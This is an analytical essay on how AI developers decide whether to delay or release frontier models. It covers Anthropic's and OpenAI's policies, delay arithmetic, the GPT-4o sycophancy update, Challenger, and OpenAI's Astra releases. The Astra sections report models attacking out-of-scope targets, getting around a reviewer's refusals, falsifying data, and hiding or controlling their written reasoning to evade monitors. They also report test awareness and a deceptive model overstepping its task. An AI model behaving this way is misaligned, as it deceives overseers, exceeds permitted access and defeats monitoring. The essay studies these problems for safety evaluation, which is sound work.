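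GovAI's researchers still see a real loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report admitting high risk while defending the release will not attract the same attention. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also think that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

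On balance, though, they came to view the rewrite more favourably. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. If it had kept the promise and used the footnote, it would have had a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred an honest weaker commitment to a strong one that the company would not follow, and noted that no existing safeguard had become weaker.

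The August report gives this defence some support. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A company that only wanted to look safe would have published neither. But disclosure helps outsiders only if they can act on it, and the new policy contains no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

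### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI included a similar idea in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

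Under these conditions, a rumour about a rival's plans would not be enough to invoke the clause, and OpenAI could not adjust its safeguards quietly. The reasoning behind the clause is also sound for some safeguards. If anyone can download a model that will write a particular kind of attack code, refusing the same request mostly inconveniences honest users.

The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer still allows a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards until they stopped only 60% and still be more protective than the rival, although 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this. But once attackers can use the rival's model, the increase caused by OpenAI may look small, for the same reason that each of ten developers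 can call its 1% small. The clause would be safer if it set a minimum level of protection that applied regardless of what rivals did.

The two companies also differ in timing. OpenAI's clause applies once a competitor has already acted, whereas Anthropic changed its whole policy because of what competitors might do. OpenAI therefore keeps a stronger default, at least in its written policy. Anthropic has been more open that it might go ahead when the risk is high, and has committed to explaining why.

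### Who may accept the risk

These tests don't establish who has the right to apply them. A release benefits the company's owners and customers, but a pandemic or a failed power grid would also harm people who have never used the model. In the example above, the $500 million of benefits easily outweighs the $5 million of expected harm, and this would be true even if all the benefits went to one group and all the harm fell on another.

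Koessler and colleagues list consent alongside ALARP as a way to make a risk acceptable, and it works for a patient who agrees to an operation. It cannot work in the same way for frontier AI, because a developer cannot ask 8 billion people, and one refusal would block every release. Accepting a website's terms of use is no substitute, because people who never visit the site are also at risk.

Drivers and factories also impose risks on strangers without asking, but most people who face the risk from traffic benefit from roads, and lawmakers set the speed limits and require insurance. With frontier AI, a handful of companies create the risk and largely choose the limits themselves. The imbalance is greatest for models that never go on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using a more capable model internally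 and had no plans to release it. The public may gain indirectly from the research such a model does, but it bears part of the risk without being able to use the model or refuse it.

A public body usually decides on everyone's behalf how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate authority to set risk limits, and US nuclear regulators have consulted the public about theirs. Limits can reflect fairness as well as total risk. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

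California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, but the developer writes the framework and doesn't have to include a limit on risk. To give its acceptance of risk more authority, a company could publish its limit and chosen test before it finishes training a model. People who would bear the risk could then object before the company had a product to sell.

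## Weighing doubt against the cost of delay

A release that passes the company's chosen test may still be worth postponing. Delay reduces risk, but the developer loses revenue and people who would benefit from the model wait longer for it. Delay is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than these losses.

### A four-week delay

Take a model with a 1% chance of having a fault that would cause $20 billion of harm. If the fault exists, four more weeks of testing would find and fix it 60% of the time. The delay would cost $80 million: $50 million in profit for the developer and $30 million in benefits for users. The expected harm it prevents is:

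0.01 × 0.6 × $20 billion = $120 million

This is $40 million more than the cost, so waiting is better. But fairly small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | $80 million | Wait |
| The chance of a fault is 0.5% | $60 million | $80 million | Launch |
| Testing fixes the fault 30% of the time | $60 million | $80 million | Launch |
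| The developer could withdraw the model after half the harm | $60 million | $80 million | Launch |
| Customers leave for a rival during the delay | $120 million | $150 million | Launch |
| The fault would cause $200 billion of harm | $1.2 billion | $80 million | Wait |

With the other figures unchanged, launching is the better choice if the chance of a fault is below about 0.67%, or if testing would fix the fault less than 40% of the time. Few developers can estimate the chance of a rare fault to within a factor of two, so they cannot settle close cases with this calculation. It is more useful when the gap between the two options is large, or when people disagree and need to identify which figure they dispute.

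The same method can help a developer decide how long to wait. If another four weeks of testing would fix 60% of the remaining faults, it would prevent another $48 million of expected harm, again at a cost of $80 million. The developer should therefore launch after the first delay, with $80 million of expected harm remaining, unless it follows the stricter ALARP test. Under that test, spending $80 million to prevent $48 million of expected harm may not be grossly disproportionate. In practice, later weeks of testing may find even less, because testers usually look first where they expect trouble.

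### When others bear most of the harm

A developer that would pay for only a tenth of the harm would save $12 million by waiting but lose $50 million in profit. It therefore has a financial reason to launch, even though society would be $40 million better off if it waited. Waiting would make financial sense for the developer only if it had to pay for at least 42% of the harm.

Liability law can raise the share of harm that a developer bears. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Amodei does not think liability is enough on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees because "the incentives do not line up". Victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model or prove that its developer was careless. A company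 also can't pay more than it has, so one that caused $2 trillion of harm and could pay $200 billion would bear only a tenth of the harm, even under the strictest law.

A fixed testing period would limit a company's control over when to deploy a model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of a new model's exact weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety tests for a set number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90, because problems with memory, long tasks and large groups of agents take longer to appear. A company could not shorten the period to meet a launch date, but it could still run poor tests during that time.

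### Results that could change the decision

In the four-week example, the developer releases the same model 99.4% of the time, just later. Testing helps only in the other 0.6% of cases, where it prevents $20 billion of harm each time. If the developer had promised customers a date and would launch even after finding the fault, the delay would cost it $80 million and prevent none of that harm.

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from seeing a result before making a decision. A developer can check whether a test has any such value by writing down beforehand what it would do after each possible result. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, it should not delay the launch for the test.

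A test does not have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose the four weeks of testing also raise a false alarm for 5% of sound models. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Almost nine alarms in ten are false, but the remaining 11% chance of $20 billion in harm is an expected loss of about $2.2 billion, which would justify many more weeks of investigation. Without an alarm, the chance of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.4%.

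### Testers' unease and the GPT-4o update

Sometimes the only warning is a tester's feeling that something is wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

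The update had generally done well in automated evaluations. OpenAI had also run an A/B test comparing it with the old version, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the measured results ahead of the testers' judgement.

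The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the update was sycophantic, because people often like being flattered. If a sound update had, say, an 80% chance of pleasing users and a sycophantic one had a 90% chance, a good result should have slightly increased suspicion of sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because user approval influenced both the training and the test, the test was unlikely to reveal a model that had learned to please people too much.

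The testers' unease was vague, but it did not have the same bias. How much weight it deserved depends on how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI's account does not include. Suppose 10% of updates are sycophantic and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those. If they also feel uneasy about 20% of sound updates, their unease raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to 31%. If they feel uneasy about half of sound updates, it rises only to 15%. A company can learn how seriously to take its testers' hunches by recording them and how they turned out.

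In this case, waiting would have done little harm because the previous version worked, and a few days spent writing a test for sycophancy could have changed the decision. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the testers had not said what to look for. But OpenAI could have asked them to work out what was bothering them before it released the update to everyone.

OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If 1 in 100,000 of them had acted on harmful advice, that would have been 5,000 people, and withdrawing the model could not have undone what they did.

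OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It had previously used evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release, so they were of little use in deciding whether to launch. The promise makes testers' judgements more useful, although OpenAI did not specify how strong their concerns would have to be to block a launch.

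### Matching the response to the doubt

The best response to a doubt depends on what could settle it. Testing before launch cannot reveal everything about how people will use a model. For example, OpenAI had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus of its safety work, and recognised how common this use had become only after the GPT-4o update.

| What could settle the doubt | Example | Response |
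|---|---|---|
| More testing | Does a repaired filter stop a known jailbreak? | Delay |
| Limited use | Do people rely on the model for major personal decisions? | Staged release |
| No available method | Does a model that recognises tests have a hidden goal? | Withhold it if the possible harm is severe |

A delay for testing should end when the developer has an answer, which may be before or after the planned date. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. A delay is the right response because testing can show whether better classifiers meet such a standard.

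Staged release is better for problems that appear only in real use, if the first group is large enough to reveal them. If a problem affects 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a trial with 30,000 users has about a 5% chance. The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, but it measured whether people liked the model and didn't show in enough detail how the model behaved toward them.

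Starting with a small group of users is much less reassuring if one person could cause a catastrophe. Reducing the number of users from a million to a thousand lowers the chance that a terrorist is among them, but it does not make an attack less severe. For this kind of risk, vetting users carefully matters more than keeping the group small.

Some doubts may remain after both testing and limited use. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, another month of the same tests would not help, and a developer that kept testing until it felt comfortable would probably launch having learned nothing important. The developer should instead withhold the model until researchers have a better method, or limit access so severely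 that a model with a hidden goal could do little damage.

Westover's claim may be too pessimistic about models whose abilities are still limited, since METR could judge the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low for that reason. Withholding a model from customers does not protect against dangers inside the company, such as the theft of its research. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model before slowing down to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than the driver expects.

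### Losses nobody can undo

Expected value works best for a company that makes many similar decisions and can recover from its losses. An insurer can cover the losses of one bad year with profits from several good ones. But a developer cannot use later profits to make up for a disaster that destroys the company or much more. If it makes 100 releases, each with an independent 1% chance of such a disaster, the chance of at least one is 63%.

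A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't get them back once they are published. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. The four-week calculation leaves this out, so it can understate the benefit of waiting when a launch would be hard to reverse.

Deep uncertainty is a separate problem. If the evidence cannot show whether the chance of a fault is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the four-week delay could prevent anything from $12 million to $1.2 billion of expected harm. Choosing 1% because it lies in the middle gives a definite answer, but the evidence does not support 1% over the other two figures.

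One alternative is to compare how badly each choice could turn out across the whole range. If the chance is 0.1%, waiting wastes $68 million. If it is 10%, launching gives up the $1.12 billion net gain from waiting. A cautious developer would therefore wait. However, this method gives whoever sets the top of the range great influence over the decision.

Very large harms are a problem for both methods. If the fault could cause $100 trillion of harm, even a 1 in 750,000 chance of it would justify the four-week delay. The same calculation would justify further delays as long as testing still had some chance of finding the fault. Like a strict precautionary principle, it could keep almost any powerful model off the market indefinitely.

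Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year, a four-week delay would lead to about 77 deaths, which are as irreversible as deaths from a cyberattack on a hospital. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and later resume from a worse position. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, goes further and argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably end the boom and might mean nobody ever develops superintelligence.

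KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it unlikely that society would abandon such a useful technology for a very long time. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She and wolajacy are mostly exchanging intuitions about a halt to AI development in general, which is very different from holding back one product for a month. Investors, at least, seem able to tolerate a short delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced that it had postponed training its next model. One day's share price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause of several years.

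The losses from delaying a release usually build up week by week. The developer can end a delay at any time, but it may be unable to stop a catastrophe once one begins. This is a good reason to accept a short delay when the possible harm is extreme and further work could reduce it. The reason weakens as the delay gets longer, because the losses continue while each extra week of testing tends to find less.

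### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Amodei's announcement on November 30, 2026, combined several delays with different purposes:

- **Training:** Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- **General release:** It paused the release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers.
- **Internal use:** It restricted one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

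*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reasons for the training delay. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No safety incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the 14-day wait would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects the wait to achieve more if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

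For comparison, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how that waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a limit on the share of computing power that companies could use to make their models more capable.

| Measure | Forecast delay | Source |
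|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

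A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The forecasts aren't independent, since they all come from the AI Futures Project or use its model. They are also highly uncertain, so the difference between the measures is more informative than any exact number of days.

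The three-day training delay gives society very little extra time, less than 1% of a year. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that slowing down by "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the 14-day wait far too short. He assumes that six more generations of models would lead to a point of no return, so the waits would add 84 days in total. He thinks Anthropic should stop developing such models, whatever its competitors do.

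The forecast measures only one possible benefit of the delay. Anthropic said it wanted to make its next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks could be enough to do that without changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose the model had a 2% chance of being stolen, a theft would cause $50 billion of harm, and six weeks of security work halved the chance. The delay would prevent $500 million of expected harm, even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only an hour. A better measure of the delay's value would be how much security and alignment had improved by January, and whether Anthropic could have made the same improvements without waiting.

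A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and would have used its computing power for later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would be less of a sacrifice, but the security work could be just as useful. The extra staff may matter more than the six weeks. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

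Anthropic may extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. The next few weeks of work could therefore inform the decision to start training, as well as provide protection. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company is satisfied. If Anthropic published the security measures and alignment results it required before ending the delay, others could judge whether it had waited long enough.

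The 14-day wait has a fixed length, so it may end before testers have answered their questions. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents, so at that pace a two-week wait would not have revealed it. Lifland nevertheless sees the wait as useful practice for longer ones. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's experiment could show how much safety testing a company can complete while its researchers wait to use a new model.

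## Commercial and schedule pressure on the release decision

Any calculation of whether to delay a release starts from an estimate of how likely the model is to have a fault. The people who make that estimate usually know the launch date, and they may know that a rival is launching the same week. This pressure can lower their estimate without anyone lying, because it affects how long they test, whether the model must be proven safe or proven unsafe, and how much earlier successful launches reassure them.

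### How pressure lowers the estimate

Testing time is the easiest part of a release schedule to cut. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault. If it does, testers would take ten days on average to find the fault, and would be equally likely to find it on each day they keep looking. The chance that they still have not found it after t days is then e^(−t/10).

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the fault, if there is one | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
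|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 7.6% |
| 14 | 75% | 2.7% |
| 28 | 94% | 0.7% |

A company can truthfully announce that its testers found nothing after either 3 days or 28, but the shorter test hardly changes the odds.

Pressure can also shift the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence leaves a 10% chance of a serious fault. A company will wait if it must show that the chance is below 1% before launching, but it will launch if doubters must show that a fault is more likely than not. Companies rarely announce this change, which can happen in a single meeting when a manager asks the people with doubts what proof they have.

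A run of successful launches makes both problems worse, because people start to see long tests as wasteful and doubters as timid. The best-documented example is NASA's space shuttle programme.

### The Challenger launch

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint.

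The shuttle's design did not allow for any damage to the rings. But hot gas eroded one on the second flight, in November 1981, and engineers found more erosion on later flights. After a cold launch in January 1985, the damage to one ring was a third of its radius deep. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

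Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this claim in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Nobody could reliably explain why some rings eroded more than others, so erosion that went a third of the way through a ring on one flight might go all the way through on the next.

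Officials also treated the shuttle's record as evidence of safety. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without such a loss. If the engineers were right, the chance of that record was:

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79, or 79%

If the managers were right, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was almost 100%. The run was also likely under the other estimate, which put the failure rate a thousand times higher, so the record gave almost no help in choosing between them. By the rule for clean test records, 24 successes could not even rule out a failure rate of about 12% per flight.

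In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger accident. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Each time the O-rings eroded, engineers and managers analysed the damage, concluded that it was tolerable, and then used it as the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Her explanation is more worrying than the popular one, because honest people at a company with good procedures could do the same.

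On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. The forecast for the morning was below freezing. NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour to confer. During that discussion, Jerald Mason told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch over its engineers' objections.

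Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected to the launch, later testified that they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the engineers' objections.

The engineers could not prove their case that night, partly because they compared only the flights with damaged rings. One of those had been warm, at 75°F, so the damage did not seem to depend on temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones was:

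(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 300

NASA and Thiokol already had these figures. One more day might have been enough for someone to put them together.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, whereas NASA could not call back a booster after ignition. The developer can therefore reasonably launch with more remaining doubt about safety than NASA could, unless a single user could cause the harm within hours. Publishing a model's weights is much more like launching a rocket, because the developer cannot recall them.

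The AI developer's position is worse in other ways. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, while rubber stiffens in the cold either way. Attackers also look for a model's weaknesses on purpose. All 24 shuttle flights used the same basic joint, but each new frontier model has abilities that its predecessors lacked, so a record of safe releases is even less informative about the next one.

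Another difference is that astronauts volunteer for a dangerous job, while most people whom a frontier model could harm never agreed to the risk. However, nobody had told Challenger's crew about the problem with the O-rings.

Challenger is famous partly because the engineers who warned against the launch were right. Engineers also raise doubts before many launches that go well, but those launches get much less attention. The case shows how pressure can lead people to overrule a good warning, but it isn't evidence of how often such warnings are correct.

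### OpenAI slows down Astra

Outsiders can see in unusual detail how OpenAI made four decisions about its Astra models under pressure between August and November 2026.

One source of pressure was the recent break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI's agents were working on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. OpenAI responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, outsiders had less protection from OpenAI's own experiments than from customers' use of its products.

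Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattack. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. It paused work that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring all agents that used the model, including during training. Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

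This is how a precautionary rule should work. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it built Astra, so its staff only had to ask whether the model might have reached that level, and that possibility was enough to trigger action. Thiokol's engineers had instead been expected to prove that a launch was unsafe. But outsiders cannot tell how much work OpenAI stopped, what it lost by pausing, or whether tests earlier in training would have raised the same concern.

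### The evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra

Twenty-five days after that announcement, on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The main evidence was a comparison with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
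| Attacked "honeypot" targets outside the task | 56% | None |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | None |
| Tried to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests, compared with 41% for the older model. OpenAI explains in the system card that its fixed jailbreak tests target the model without the filters that protect the public product, so they understate the protection customers' requests would meet. The tests also overstate the improvement, because the prompts came from attacks designed to beat earlier OpenAI models, which were bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had probably learned more than how to refuse known attacks.

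For the honeypot test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second target in the software around each one. A model that attacked the planted target was cheating, much as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. The safeguards were set only to observe, so the test measured the model's own restraint. OpenAI built the test after the break-in and did not create training exercises to match it, although Astra's training did penalise cheating in other tasks. Astra solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately, so it is less likely to have simply given up.

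The result is encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test used only two planted services, in unusually hard challenges, and is limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the problem was deliberately impossible. A model might leave a tempting target alone because of that suspicion, which would make the result less encouraging.

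UK AISI's tests, which OpenAI published in the same card, were less reassuring. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the task, with methods that included malicious code and fake identities. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs, but customers often give unclear instructions. OpenAI released the model while AISI was still investigating whether Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the setting was simulated.

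Another outside group, Apollo Research, had three days to test Astra, with high-speed access to its reasoning on only two of them. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

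OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Businesses got access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their software, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that subscribers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Defenders can patch some urgent flaws in a few days, but a staged release that short cannot reveal much about problems that take weeks to appear. Restrictions on advanced hacking work were a stronger protection. Astra would help with code review and patching but refuse to write working exploits, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

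The public evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Astra was safer than the model before it. It does not show how wide the remaining margin was, because OpenAI published no estimate of the risk and no limit to compare it with. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI chose the launch date once it had enough evidence or stopped collecting evidence to meet a date it had already chosen. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had taken "some extra time" to meet its safety standards, which is consistent with both explanations.

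### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI disclosed on the day of the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra wrote shorter reasoning, left out more incriminating details, and could control what it wrote much better than earlier models.

OpenAI measured how well models can control their written reasoning by asking them to follow odd rules in it, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. Among passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then it gave the right answer. This reasoning alone would have given a monitor no information about how Astra reached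 that answer.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considers a model's alignment the main protection and monitoring an extra layer. Its tests also showed that Astra was more likely to respect restrictions. Most of the worrying results came from experiments in which OpenAI had told the model to hide its behaviour.

That argument has a weakness, because some of the evidence for better alignment depends on the same monitoring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted serious misbehaviour by using a monitor to judge each model's reasoning. The count fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour, there were about 81 real cases. If Astra misbehaved just as often, the monitor caught only 42% of its cases. The detection rate seems unlikely to have fallen that far, but a smaller fall could explain part of the improvement.

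OpenAI also promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit, and without one, each new model can become the standard for the next, as each damaged O-ring did at NASA. But OpenAI measured the problem and published it, whereas the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch had not heard the engineers' objections.

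### The cancelled release and its successor

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Its main attraction and its main fault were closely related, because a model that rarely stops to ask saves its users time but can also do more damage before anyone notices a mistake.

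The cancellation is the best public evidence that OpenAI's safety process can stop a product. It is stronger evidence than a delay because the company gave up a launch instead of postponing it. But OpenAI's most capable public model, GPT-6 Astra, was only 25 days old, so cancelling an upgrade probably cost much less than cancelling Astra itself would have.

The decision also shows how little outsiders know about the standard for release. OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for misalignment, and the company did not publish how deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra was or how deceptive it could have been and still passed. "Didn't quite" could mean a near miss or be a polite description of a bad failure. The company confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so the public might not otherwise have heard about it. It was also unclear to readers what OpenAI had decided,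 since the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay.

On October 26, OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model with the same version number. On November 17, 50 days after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary of the main safety results.

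| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
| Reporting known obstacles in its work | Omits them more often |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Fell, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Evaluation awareness | More signs of it |
| Evading monitors of its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Ability to improve AI | First OpenAI model at the High level to go on public release |

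These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so they do not show how far OpenAI had corrected the faults that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Deception was one of those faults, and GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one form of honesty. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been far better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but readers have no figure for GPT-6.1 Astra and so cannot tell how close its successor came to failing.

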